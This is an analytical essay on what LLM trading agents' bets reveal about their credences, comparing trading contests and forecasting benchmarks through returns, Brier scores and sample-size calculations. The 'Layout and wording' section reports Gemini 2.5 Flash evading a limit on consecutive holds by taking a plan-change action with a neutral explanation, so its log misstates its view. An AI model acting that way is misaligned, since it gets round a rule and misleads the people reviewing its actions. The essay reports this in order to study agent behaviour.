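### The same forecasts under five trading rules

Raven-Agent separates forecasting from betting, so its developers could change how it bets without changing its forecasts. In an experiment they published in July 2026, they used the forecasts and prices saved during live trading to calculate what five trading rules would have earned. They treated each position as held until settlement, or valued it at the market price if the contract had not settled.

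| Trading rule | Bets | Total staked | Profit or loss | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on every forecast with an edge | 58 | $580 | −$62 | −10.7% |
| The same bets, with stakes proportional to the edge | 58 | $580 | −$322 | −55.5% |
| $10 on every edge above five percentage points | 48 | $480 | −$45 | −9.3% |
| $10 on every bet that passed Raven-Agent's filters | 42 | $420 | −$20 | −4.7% |
| The same filtered bets, with quarter-Kelly stakes | 42 | $820 | +$131 | +15.9% |

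A forecaster that always answers 50% gets a Brier score of 0.25, since its squared error is 0.5² whatever happens. Raven-Agent's archived forecasts scored 0.329, which is worse, and even those that passed the filters scored 0.258. The profit therefore came from how the software filtered out bets and divided the money among the rest, not from accurate probabilities.

The filters rejected a bet when the market data was old, the model's confidence was low, the market was thin or the agent already had too much money staked on the event. The 16 bets they removed had lost about $42 at $10 each. The remaining 42 bets lost slightly at $10 each but returned +15.9% with quarter Kelly stakes, so the bets with larger stakes must have done better than the others. Stakes proportional to the edge returned −55.5% on all 58 bets. The developers didn't try quarter Kelly on all 58 bets or edge-proportional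 stakes on the filtered 42, so the experiment can't show how much of the difference between the two returns came from the filters and how much from the staking formula.

The size of the gain is uncertain too. Resampling the 42 bets gave a 95% interval of 3.8% to 30.0%, but this method does not account for related bets tending to win or lose together. An earlier archive of 90 bets had much better forecasts, with a Brier score of 0.188, and made 10.9% with a flat $10 on each bet.

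A reader who saw only the five returns could think they came from five forecasters of very different ability. If the reader also assumed that all five bet the same fraction of the Kelly stake, the reader would infer different credences from their stakes, even though all five used the same probability.

### Layout and wording

In Alpha Arena the models chose their own trades, so the prompt had more influence. Nof1 at first listed market data from newest to oldest and said so in the prompt, but several models still read it from oldest to newest. They would read 110, 108, 106 as a fall to 106, when the price had risen to 110. If a model sold for this reason, the sale would reflect what it believed was happening, but not what it would have believed if it had read the data correctly. The mistake disappeared when Nof1 reversed the order. Models also behaved inconsistently when the prompt used "free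 collateral" and "available cash" for the same thing, until Nof1 defined the terms.

Nof1's prompt also instructed the models to take fewer, larger positions and size them according to confidence, so those patterns partly reflect the instructions. The prompt required a plan for closing each position, so a written plan doesn't show that the model would have made one without being told to.

A model may also get around an instruction in a way that misleads an observer. One test version let the model hold at most three times in a row and offered it another action for changing its trading plan. Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning included a complaint that it could not hold a fourth time. It then used the plan-change action, gave a neutral explanation, and went back to holding. In a list of its actions, the plan change would look like a new view of the market.

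The most controlled evidence on wording comes from tests that Barton and colleagues ran before opening their vaults to the public. They replayed 3,000 saved trading situations with different prompts. When the sentence "Every trade costs 2.3% in fees" was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, the model mentioned fees in 3% of its reasoning. Moving the sentence to the first paragraph raised this to 74%. At one stage, nearly a third of the agents' decisions not to trade were mainly about fees. The researchers brought this below 10% by presenting the fee next to the tokens' typical daily price moves.

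Agents also sometimes treated numerical guides and limits as targets. Barton and colleagues had added minimum rates of inaction as a loose guide for each level of the owners' trading-activity setting, but the model aimed for those rates. Agents at the highest setting then traded in 8.3% of cycles, compared with 10.7% at the middle setting. Some agents read "allocate up to 33%" as an instruction to keep a third of their money in each token. An observer could easily mistake such a stake for a considered judgement of the token's prospects.

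Models that were given a memory of their past decisions began to cite rules that nobody had written. In one set of tests, 57% of the model's decisions to sell cited invented rules, such as "Hierarchy rule #2". After the researchers told the model that its past decisions were context and not precedent, banned invented rules and removed law-like wording from the prompt, the figure fell to 3%. Agents that saw a record of their recent actions also began to base trades on elapsed time, citing the fact that the last trade was six cycles ago.

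Another kind of prompt change gave the model information it had lacked. The game periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value and compensated its holders. When it eliminated a token called DOGPANTS, the price crashed and agents placed 4,938 sell orders in three hours, although holding could have paid better. Their prompt had put the crash first. After Barton and colleagues rewrote it to explain the payout before the crash, the share of capital that the affected agents kept invested rose from 42.9% to 78.0%. Learning about a payout gives a trader good reason to value the token more, which moving a sentence about fees does not.

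### One model under several prompts

Alpha Arena's season 1.5 ran each model with four prompts at the same time. A science-fair paper by Lu gives results for seven of the eight models with the baseline prompt and in monk mode, which stressed preserving capital and trading less.

| Model | Profit or loss, baseline | Profit or loss, monk mode | Fees, baseline | Fees, monk mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
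| DeepSeek V3.1 | −$5,053 | +$730 | $1,305 | $1,923 |
| Grok 4.20 | +$48 | +$366 | $966 | $298 |
| GPT-5.1 | −$1,959 | −$1,252 | $907 | $529 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −$5,425 | −$1,915 | $2,086 | $364 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −$6,494 | −$1,094 | $1,876 | $1,067 |
| Kimi K2 | −$5,765 | −$1,045 | $2,114 | $1,830 |
| Qwen3-Max | −$4,137 | −$679 | $1,299 | $582 |

All seven did better in monk mode, and their average loss fell from about $4,100 to $700. Lower fees explain part of the improvement for most of them. Claude's fees fell by about $1,700 and its loss by $3,500, so fees could account for up to half of its improvement. But DeepSeek paid more in fees in monk mode and used the same average leverage, 9.4, with both prompts. Its result improved by nearly $5,800 because it held different positions, or held them at different times.

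Aigazine reports that Grok 4.20 returned 34.59% in the version that showed the model its rivals' results, 3.66% in monk mode, 1.93% in the high-leverage version and 0.48% with the baseline prompt. These returns average 10.2%, while Sina gives an average of 12.11% for the same four accounts, so the two outlets probably took their figures at different times. Someone who saw only the best account might think the model held beliefs about technology shares that its other three accounts didn't reflect.

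However, each model had only one account per prompt. Models often choose differently when given the same prompt twice, and leverage magnifies the resulting gains and losses, so two baseline accounts might also have ended thousands of dollars apart. All seven models did better in monk mode, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the general pattern, though their results were not fully independent because they traded the same few shares in the same weeks. Chance remains a serious possibility for DeepSeek's swing alone. Nof1 could have measured how much results vary by chance by running several accounts per model with each prompt.

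### A fixed menu and an open search

Prediction Arena's six original models chose from the same 29 series of markets on Kalshi but searched the whole exchange on Polymarket. Zhang and colleagues report that between 9 February and 9 March 2026, the models lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi and 1.1% on Polymarket. They conclude that platform design has a profound effect on how models perform.

The published Kalshi return of −22.6% doesn't fit the dates given. It appears to cover the full 57-day contest and only five models, because it exactly matches their average return over that period. The sixth, Grok 4.1 Fast, made no trades on Polymarket, and including it brings the Kalshi average to −24.0%. The Polymarket figure covers four weeks and all six models, counting Grok 4.1 Fast as a return of zero. The five models that traded there lost 1.4%.

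Zhang and colleagues don't give Kalshi balances for 9 February, but they give returns up to 14 February. From then until 9 March, the six Kalshi accounts shrank by about 11% on average. The true gap between the platforms is therefore probably much smaller than the published one, though still large.

The simplest explanation for the remaining difference is that the models bet less on Polymarket. They made 481 trades there in four weeks, about 17 a day between them, compared with about 51 a day on Kalshi. Returns on an account depend on how much of it the model bets. A model that has $10,000 and loses a fifth of what it bets will lose 1% of its account if it bets $500 and 20% if it bets $10,000. Zhang and colleagues do not report returns per dollar bet, which would show whether the bets themselves did equally well on both exchanges.

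Open search may also have helped the models find events they understood. On Kalshi, most of their settled positions were in weather markets. But four of the five models that traded on Polymarket won a smaller share of their settled positions there than on Kalshi. The exception was the early Grok 4.20, which won 71.4% on Polymarket but made only 18 trades. GLM-4.7 won only 10.5% there but lost almost nothing, which suggests small stakes or cheap contracts.

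The platforms also differed in other ways. Polymarket's prices may have been easier to beat, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. The Polymarket harness let models store beliefs and plans for later cycles, and its search tools left out markets with little trading. The Kalshi accounts entered the period with old positions and with prompts that listed their recent losses. The newer models, which traded simulated money on both platforms over the same three days, showed no general advantage on Polymarket. Gemini 3.1 Pro gained 6.0% there, but Claude Opus 4.6 lost 10.1% while nearly breaking even on Kalshi. To isolate the effect of the menu, researchers would have to use one exchange and one set of tools, and let some copies of a model search freely while others chose from a fixed list.

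### Changing the model or the framework

In the vaults on Base, the owners' settings had a large effect on how the agents traded. Agents with the lowest trade-size setting spent about 2% of their available ether on a purchase, and those with the highest spent about 95%. The share of cycles with a trade ranged from 2.8% to 16.8% depending on the trading-activity setting. The size of a purchase mostly reflected the owner's setting, so it is weak evidence of the agent's confidence. Every agent ran on the same model, so these results can't show how much the choice of model affects trading.

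*When Agents Trade* (Qian, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes the Agent Market Arena, which ran five models, all much older than today's best, in each of four frameworks. One framework was a single agent with a memory, and another was a team of analysts who debated before a trader decided. Each agent received the same daily news and prices and chose to buy, sell or hold Tesla, the drug company BioMarin, bitcoin and ether. The agents traded simulated money in August and September 2025. Qian and colleagues conclude that the framework affected results more than the model did.

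One framework accounts for a large part of that result. HedgeFundAgent, which imitates a team of famous investors, returned −29.15% on Tesla and +39.66% on ether with every one of the five models. Its volatility and largest fall were also identical across the models. Qian and colleagues attribute this consistency to the framework's many sub-agents, which reduce the influence of any one model. But that seems unlikely to make two months of daily decisions match exactly. Either something in the framework overrode the models, or there is an error in the software or the published results.

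Without HedgeFundAgent, the effects of the framework and the model are closer in size. On Tesla, two accounts that used the same model in different frameworks ended an average of 28 percentage points apart, compared with 18 for two that used different models in the same framework. (With HedgeFundAgent included, the figures are 32 and 13.) The framework also mattered somewhat more on ether, while the two mattered about equally on BioMarin and bitcoin.

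Which model did better also depended on the framework. In the single-agent framework, GPT-4.1 made 41% on Tesla and Gemini 2.0 Flash made 11%. In the team of analysts, GPT-4.1 lost 39% and Gemini gained 22%. Each combination was run only once, so some of this may be luck, but it is a reason not to rank models by their results in a single framework.

Even the meaning of an action depends on the system. Qian and colleagues define "hold" as keeping the current position, but their formula for returns gives any day of "hold" a return of zero, as if the agent had sold everything. To stay invested in Tesla, a model would have had to output "buy" every day.

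### Whose credence a position expresses

A position could reflect the credence of the model itself, the model with a particular prompt, or the whole system, including the code.

A trading agent's beliefs can be attributed to the model rather than the harness because the model's training supplies the general knowledge and reasoning that turn data into a forecast, and because models behave differently in the same harness. In Nof1's tests, Grok 4 kept its positions longest and Gemini 2.5 Pro traded most. If a tendency persists when the prompt changes, it is reasonable to attribute it to the model. But a tendency to hold or to trade is not a credence in a particular event. The Alpha Arena models had the price of bitcoin on 19 October only because the harness included it in their prompts, so without a prompt they could not have had a credence about that morning's market.

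This favours attributing the beliefs to the prompted model. People also form credences from what they read, and we still count a woman's belief about the economy as hers if she got it from a newspaper. On this view, it is no objection that the agents valued DOGPANTS more after they learned about the payout. Changes to the prompt that add no information are a harder problem. If moving a sentence changes the probability a model would give, its credence is tied to one arrangement of words and may not hold under another. But people's answers also shift with the order of questions, and we still credit them with beliefs, though less precise ones.

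The case for attributing beliefs to the whole system is strongest with Raven-Agent, where the model never decides whether to bet or how much. On the functionalist view, a credence must respond to evidence and guide choice, and here only the model and the code together do both. In one of Raven-Agent's configurations, a program combines the model's estimates with the market price, so the final probability may not be one that the model would state. Barton and colleagues also argue for studying the whole path from user to exchange, but their aim is to explain how reliably agents act, not what they believe.

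Caps and exit rules do not fit this view well. If code cuts a bet from 40% of the bankroll to 15%, no part of the system has become less confident about the event. A known rule can also make the probability easier to recover. Raven-Agent's stake on oil was 18.1% at a price of 0.346, and its code uses quarter Kelly, so the probability behind it was

0.346 + 4 × 0.181 × (1 − 0.346) = 0.82.

The order adds nothing to the log, but an outsider who knew the rule could have worked out the logged number from the order. Nobody can do this when a model chooses its own stakes by an unknown method.

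When a model chooses its own trades in a contest, the beliefs behind them are most defensibly attributed to the model as prompted. For a system like Raven-Agent, it is clearer to say that a rule acted on a probability, then ask what produced that probability. In both cases, a claim about what a model believes in general needs evidence from more than one set of prompts, tools and trading rules.

Researchers could get that evidence by replaying the same saved news to two models in two harnesses and asking each combination for the probability of a defined event, such as a rate cut, as well as an order. The answers might form one of these patterns:

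| What the probability depends on | Model A, harness 1 | Model A, harness 2 | Model B, harness 1 | Model B, harness 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The harness | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| The combination | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

Real answers would probably mix the three, and the researchers would need many repetitions to average out randomness. They could then change the layout without changing the evidence, such as by reversing the order of the prices. If the model's trade changed but its probability did not, the layout would have affected its goals, its caution or how it handled the trade. If both changed, the credence could be attributed at most to the model combined with that prompt.

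*Beyond Forecasting* suggests, as future work, giving Raven-Agent's archived markets to agents that choose their own trades, like those in Prediction Arena. This would show whether a model on its own would have placed the same bets that Raven-Agent's code placed for it.

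## What profits and losses can establish

Researchers mostly judge trading agents by their profits, and Barton and colleagues note that the leaderboards often cover only hours or days. Luck can easily decide the result over such short periods. Even over longer ones, profit depends on how much a model bet, when it sold and what it paid in fees, as well as on how accurate its credences were. A loss also doesn't show that a model had no credences. An agent with a firm credence of 0.70 in certain events that keeps paying 60 cents for $1 contracts on them will lose money if they happen only half the time.

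### How many bets it takes to detect an edge

Suppose a model has a credence of 0.55 in each of a series of events, the price is always 50 cents, and 55% of the events happen. Ignoring fees, the model makes 5 cents per contract on average. But each contract either gains or loses 50 cents, so the average over *n* independent bets has a standard error of about 50/√*n* cents.

A researcher wants to tell this model from one with no edge. By the usual convention, she accepts a 5% chance of finding a difference (in either direction) where none exists, and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. For that, the true edge has to be about 2.8 standard errors:

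5 = 2.8 × 50/√*n*, so √*n* = 28 and *n* ≈ 780.

The number of bets rises steeply as the edge shrinks.

| True chance of winning, at a price of 50 cents | Independent bets needed |
|---|---|
| 65% | 85 |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52.5% | 3,100 |

Prediction Arena's 700 settled positions come to about 117 per model. If a model placed 117 bets at 50 cents, each with a true 55% chance of winning, it would have only a 19% chance of showing a statistically significant edge and a 14% chance of losing money. A sample of that size can reliably detect only an edge of about 13 percentage points or more. Reliably detecting a 5-point edge would take about 780 bets, or more than a year at the contest's pace of about two settled positions a day for each model.

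The calculation also assumes that the bets are independent. Weather accounted for 71% to 97% of each model's settled positions, and Zhang and colleagues gave the models a list of markets with only five weather series. A model that misjudges one cold front may lose several bets at once. If the positions came in groups of five, with a correlation of 0.3 within each group, 117 of them would contain as much information as 117 ÷ (1 + 4 × 0.3) ≈ 53 independent bets.

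Losses by all six models are harder to attribute to bad luck. But a frequent trader can lose money to the spread even if her credences are accurate.

### Win rates and prices

While Alpha Arena was running, Polymarket offered contracts on which model would be the biggest loser. Magnus Ross's blog post about the contest, *Zero alpha* (2025), describes a bet he made on 31 October. He spent $1 on Grok contracts at 1 cent each, when his statistical forecast gave Grok a 9% chance, and lost. By his own estimate he would lose 91% of such bets and still make an average of $8 on each, so the loss is very weak evidence about whether 9% was a good estimate.

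Conversely, a trader with no edge might buy ten contracts at 95 cents on unrelated events. She would have about a 60% chance of winning all ten, which would give her a perfect record and a small profit.

A bettor breaks even when her win rate equals the price she pays, so a win rate can't be interpreted without the prices. Zhang and colleagues nonetheless treat the win rate on settled positions as their cleanest measure of accuracy. They report that some models won more than 80% of the positions they had added to, while others won fewer than 40%. But a model that wins 80% of the time loses money if it pays 85 cents, and one that wins 40% of the time makes money if it pays 30 cents. On Polymarket, the early Grok 4.20 won 71.4% of its settled positions and lost 1.85% of its account, while GLM-4.7 won 10.5% and lost only 0.09%.

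*PolyBench* (Cheng, Liu and Long, 2026), a larger simulated test, shows the same thing. It saved the news, prices and order books of thousands of Polymarket contracts during one week in February 2026 and let seven models bet on them or skip them. Stakes were proportional to each model's stated confidence, up to $10.

| Model | Bets on the winning side | Average stated confidence | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
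| Gemini 3 Flash | 75.0% | 0.855 | +6.2% |
| MiMo-V2-Flash | 62.1% | 0.859 | +17.6% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 59.1% | 0.862 | −12.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 58.0% | 0.836 | −17.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 53.5% | 0.838 | −11.4% |
| Trinity Large | 42.7% | 0.871 | −9.2% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 42.6% | 0.808 | −25.2% |

MiMo made nearly three times Gemini's return although it was right less often, and Trinity lost less money than GPT-OSS although it lost most of its bets. A few long shots that returned more than ten times the stake contributed to these results.

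MiMo's profit could easily be due to luck. Its average return per bet was only 0.02 times the standard deviation of those returns. With about 5,200 predictions per model, the average was at most about 1.4 standard errors above zero (0.02 × √5,200). Many of the contracts also belonged to the same events, so the real uncertainty is larger.

When Cheng and colleagues raised the maximum stake towards $1,000, the same predictions earned less, even though the models' credences had not changed. Larger orders used up the cheapest offers, so the models had to buy the rest at higher prices.

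### Comparisons with random trading

Another test is how often random trades would have done as well. Magnus Ross wrote a program that traded Alpha Arena's six cryptocurrencies at random, with leverage and trading frequency similar to the models'. He began in late October, when Qwen3-Max and DeepSeek had both more than doubled their money. About 10% of the random runs did as well as the best model.

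Even that figure overstates the evidence of the leader's skill, because the leader was the best of six models. If six random traders each have a 10% chance of doing that well, and their results are independent, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.9⁶ = 47%. Prices later reversed, and by the end of the season Ross saw no sign that any of the models had done better than random trading.

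This doesn't mean that the models traded at random, since Nof1 found that they had distinct and fairly stable habits. A model whose credences always matched the market's would also have no edge, however carefully it had formed them.

Repeated simulations can measure how much luck affects returns, which a live contest can't do because each day happens only once. *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) tested six models in 91 simulated runs over three periods of the American stock market, from 2020, 2022 and 2026. When Wang repeated a run with the same model and changed nothing except the random seed, the two returns differed by an average of 5.2 percentage points. In the 2026 period, the best model's average return was 8.7 points higher than the worst model's, so a single run of each model would often have ranked them in the wrong order.

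Wang then replaced the stock in each decision with a random one from the same sector on the same day, and repeated this 1,000 times. On average, the agents' real decisions ranked at the 54th percentile of the random ones, where 50 means no skill. Seven runs were in the top 5% and six in the bottom 5%, compared with the four or five expected in each by chance.

Much of what looked like skill was exposure to the market. In 2022, when American shares fell by 18.6%, all six models lost less than that on average, mainly because they held more than half their money in cash. A simple trend-following rule, which makes no forecast, gained 67.4% in 2020 and beat every agent. Wang separated stock-picking from exposure by estimating each run's alpha, the return left over after allowing for movements in the market and in styles such as growth stocks. None of the 91 alphas was statistically significant.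 But an alpha estimated from a year of data has a standard error of about 7.2 percentage points. By the same standard as before, a researcher would need about 16 years of trading to detect an agent whose stock-picking earned an extra 5% a year.

A model trading in a simulation on old data may remember what happened. When Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved in parts of 2022, without showing it any data, its guesses had a correlation of 0.69 with the real movements. For periods after its training data ended, the correlation was 0.25, which was not distinguishable from zero. *The Only Edge Was Memorized in Training* (2026) tested five models before 598 earnings announcements and after 409 falls on bad news. None beat simple rules such as buying before every announcement, and the only gains came from outcomes the models had memorised. A model that remembers an outcome may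 well have a high credence in it, but its profit is not evidence of how well it forecasts.

In Arora and Malpani's replayed Kalshi markets, an agent that traded at random lost less than an agent run by GPT-4.1 nano, mainly because it placed fewer trades.

### Scoring the probability instead

Researchers can measure how accurate a model's credences are by asking it for probabilities and scoring them. The Brier score of a forecast depends only on the stated probability and the outcome, so a model can't improve it by betting more, selling early or finding a seller offering a low price.

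The score depends on how hard the questions are. In Prophet Arena, the forecasting benchmark described in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, GPT-5 scored 0.179 on one set of events and 0.128 on a subset with fewer sports questions. The market's score also improved, from 0.188 to 0.149. Foresight Arena accounts for difficulty by measuring the model's gain over the market's score on the same questions.

For a calibrated forecaster, the expected gain has a simple form. Let *b* be the market price and *p* the forecast, and suppose the event happens with probability *p*. The expected Brier score of the price is

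*p*(1 − *b*)² + (1 − *p*)*b*² = *p* − 2*pb* + *b*²,

and the expected score of the forecast is

*p*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *p*)*p*² = *p* − *p*².

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

*p*² − 2*pb* + *b*² = (*p* − *b*)².

The expected gain is the squared gap between the forecast and the price. An average gain of 0.02 therefore means a typical gap of about 14 percentage points (√0.02 ≈ 0.14), which is a large disagreement with an active market.

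The proof requires the forecaster to be calibrated at every market price. Suppose two events have true probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the market prices them correctly. A forecaster who says 0.5 for both is calibrated in the ordinary sense, because on average half of the events she gives that probability happen. But her expected score is 0.25 and the market's is 0.09, so she loses 0.16 by ignoring the information in the market's prices.

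Nechepurenko and Shuvalov say that detecting a gain of 0.02 takes 350 forecasts. They assume a gap of 15 points between forecast and price, and a one-sided test, which looks only for forecasters better than the market. The two-sided test used above for bets would need about 440 forecasts. They say a gain of 0.01 takes four times as many forecasts as a gain of 0.02 because they keep the gap at 15 points. A calibrated forecaster with the smaller gain would be only 10 points from the price, and about 620 forecasts would be enough.

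It would be easy to compare 350 forecasts with 780 bets and conclude that scoring needs less data. In fact it needs more for the same edge. If *x* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the gain on one forecast is

(*b* − *x*)² − (*p* − *x*)² = 2(*p* − *b*)(*x* − (*p* + *b*)/2).

This is the profit from buying 2(*p* − *b*) contracts at a price halfway between the market's price and the forecaster's. For the model with a credence of 0.55 and a market price of 0.50, the halfway price is 0.525, which halves its edge. Researchers would therefore need about 3,100 forecasts to show that the model's gain was positive, four times the number of bets they would need.

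A forecasting score is a stricter test than profit. On average, a bettor makes money if her forecast and the true probability are on the same side of the price, but her forecast scores better than the price only if it is closer to the true probability.

Foresight Arena ran 50 rounds between January and April 2026, with about seven popular Polymarket questions in each. Every model had the same prompt and tools, including market data and web search.

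| Forecaster | Brier score | Average gain over the market | Standard error | Rounds with a positive gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.1945 | +0.0049 | 0.0036 | 56% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.1954 | +0.0041 | 0.0037 | 52% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.1960 | +0.0034 | 0.0035 | 52% |
| Market price | 0.1995 | 0 | – | – |
| Grok 4.1 | 0.2010 | −0.0015 | 0.0017 | 46% |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.2072 | −0.0077 | 0.0038 | 34% |
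| Random numbers | 0.3384 | −0.1390 | 0.0192 | 16% |

All five models forecast far better than random numbers would have, but none was clearly better than the market. By Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's formula, confirming a gain of 0.005 would take about 5,600 forecasts, 16 times as many as each model made. GLM-4.7's shortfall is about two standard errors, which is weak evidence when it is singled out from five models. GLM-4.7 came last here, although it had lost the least money in Prediction Arena's Kalshi contest.

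Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split each Brier score into three parts: uncertainty, calibration error and resolution. Uncertainty depends only on the questions, so it is the same for every forecaster. Resolution measures how well a forecaster separates likely events from unlikely ones. Claude and GPT-5.2 had better resolution than the market, and Gemini had the lowest calibration error, 0.0051 compared with the market's 0.0079. These differences are also very small. With 350 forecasts sorted into ten groups, even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would have a calibration error of about 0.005 by chance.

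In Foresight Arena, the models did best on crypto questions, where four of the five had a positive gain, and worst on geopolitics, where none did. But the models in PolyBench lost heavily on crypto. The two studies used different models and questions, and each Foresight Arena category had at most 84 questions, so neither result shows how well language models forecast crypto markets in general.

### Good forecasts that lose money

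Prophet Arena measured both scores and returns for the same forecasts. It gave models news and Kalshi prices for 1,367 events, about three quarters of them in sports. It then calculated what a $1 bet on every contract would have earned, with each bet placed on the side that was better value given the model's probability.

GPT-5 had the best Brier score, 0.184 compared with the market's 0.187, but betting on its forecasts under the rule returned only 94.3 cents per dollar staked. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked tenth by Brier score and first by return, at 98.2 cents. DeepSeek-R1's Brier score of 0.303 was worse than always forecasting 50% would give, yet bets on its forecasts returned 88.4 cents per dollar, slightly more than bets on those of Grok 4, which scored 0.189.

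Most of these differences in return are within the margin of error, which was about 4 cents for GPT-5 and 9 for Claude. The betting rule also required a bet every time, even when the model's forecast nearly matched the market price. A bettor with no edge, using the market's own probabilities, got back 89.9 cents per dollar under this rule. GPT-5's forecasts may have been good enough to recover some of that loss, but not all of it.

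*LLM-as-a-Prophet* also proves that a worse forecast can earn more. Suppose an event has a true probability of 0.60 and a price of 50 cents. One forecaster says 0.45 and the other says 0.90. The first has the better (lower) expected Brier score, 0.2625 compared with 0.33, but buys "no" and loses an average of 10 cents per contract. The second buys "yes" and makes an average of 10 cents per contract, even though the forecast is much less accurate than the market price, which has an expected score of 0.25.

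She makes money only because she buys one contract at a time. If she trusted her forecast and staked the full Kelly fraction, she would put 80% of her bankroll on each such bet, and over a long series the bankroll would shrink by about 25% per bet. In a real case, Raven-Agent's software also made a profit from forecasts that scored worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

Training a model to predict better can reduce its profits. In *The Losing Winner*, Jang, Kim and Zhang (2025) trained a small Qwen model to predict whether the next day's bitcoin market would be rising, flat or falling. During reinforcement learning, it got the same reward for every correct answer, however far the price moved. Its accuracy improved, but it earned less in simulated trading than the untrained model. A trader who gains 1% on six days and loses 3% on four is right 60% of the time but still loses money. Jang and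 colleagues attribute the lower earnings to this kind of mismatch between the reward and the goal of making a profit.

The model learned to name the most likely category, but its reward didn't require it to give accurate probabilities or estimate how large the price movements would be. The result therefore doesn't show that accurate credences lead to losses.

### Why the bets look overconfident

A model's bets are also a biased sample of its credences. It bets when it disagrees with the price, and it often disagrees because it has made a mistake.

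Suppose a model assigns a probability of 60% to each of 100 events, and 60 of them happen, so its forecasts are perfectly calibrated. Other traders have more information, and the market prices 50 of the events at 50 cents, of which 25 happen, and the other 50 at 70 cents, of which 35 happen. The model buys "yes" in the first group, expecting to win 60% of its bets, and wins 50%. In the second group it buys "no" at 30 cents, expecting to win 40%, and wins 30%. A researcher who looked only at the bets would find the model overconfident by ten percentage points in both groups, even though its forecasts are calibrated overall.

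Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse, because the bidder who most overestimates an item's value is the most likely to win it.

In PolyBench, the models' average stated confidence was between 10 and 44 percentage points higher than the share of bets they won. Some of this gap probably comes from selection, because Cheng and colleagues left out markets that a model skipped and bets with confidence below 0.6. They also defined confidence as a conviction score, which a model may not have treated as a probability. Selection alone is unlikely to explain a gap of 44 points, but nobody can tell how much it does explain without the models' probabilities for the markets they skipped.

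Alpha Arena has the same limitation, since its models gave confidence scores only for positions they opened. Foresight Arena avoids it by scoring a forecast on every question in a round. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov suggest that a later version might focus on the informative questions by scoring only those on which a model clearly disagrees with the market. That would reintroduce the selection effect into any measure of calibration. It would also save less time than it seems to, because a forecast close to the price has a gain close to zero and adds almost no noise to the average.

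### Disagreeing with the crowd

Zhang and colleagues argue for measuring profit because it tests whether a model is right when the crowd is wrong. A forecaster can get a respectable Brier score by agreeing with the crowd. In Foresight Arena, a program that repeated the market price would have beaten Grok 4.1 and GLM-4.7. But it would never identify a profitable bet, and would lose the spread if it bet anyway.

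An agent can get a good Brier score by copying the market price, which is a sound objection to using plain Brier scores. The objection has much less force against measuring an agent's improvement on the market's score, since a copier's improvement is always zero. Zhang and colleagues overstate what a single success shows when they say that buying at 20 cents and being proved right demonstrates a real edge. A bettor with no edge wins one in five of those bets, and it would take about 530 of them to distinguish a true chance of 25% from 20%.

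Profit still tests whether the model acts on its probabilities, which neither score can do. A model could state excellent probabilities and then back the favourite every time, as Grok nearly did in the World Cup contest. On the functionalist view, a credence has to guide choice, so a stated probability that doesn't affect the model's bets is unlikely to be one. Profit also shows whether an edge is large enough to cover trading costs.

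A contest could measure forecasting accuracy as well as profit by asking a separate copy of each model for a probability on every market the model is shown, before the model trades. If these probabilities were more accurate than the market prices over several thousand questions but the account still lost money, the cause might be the model's choice of bets, their size, closing positions early, or trading costs. If the account made money but the probabilities were less accurate than the market prices, researchers would have good reason to doubt that the profit came from accurate beliefs.
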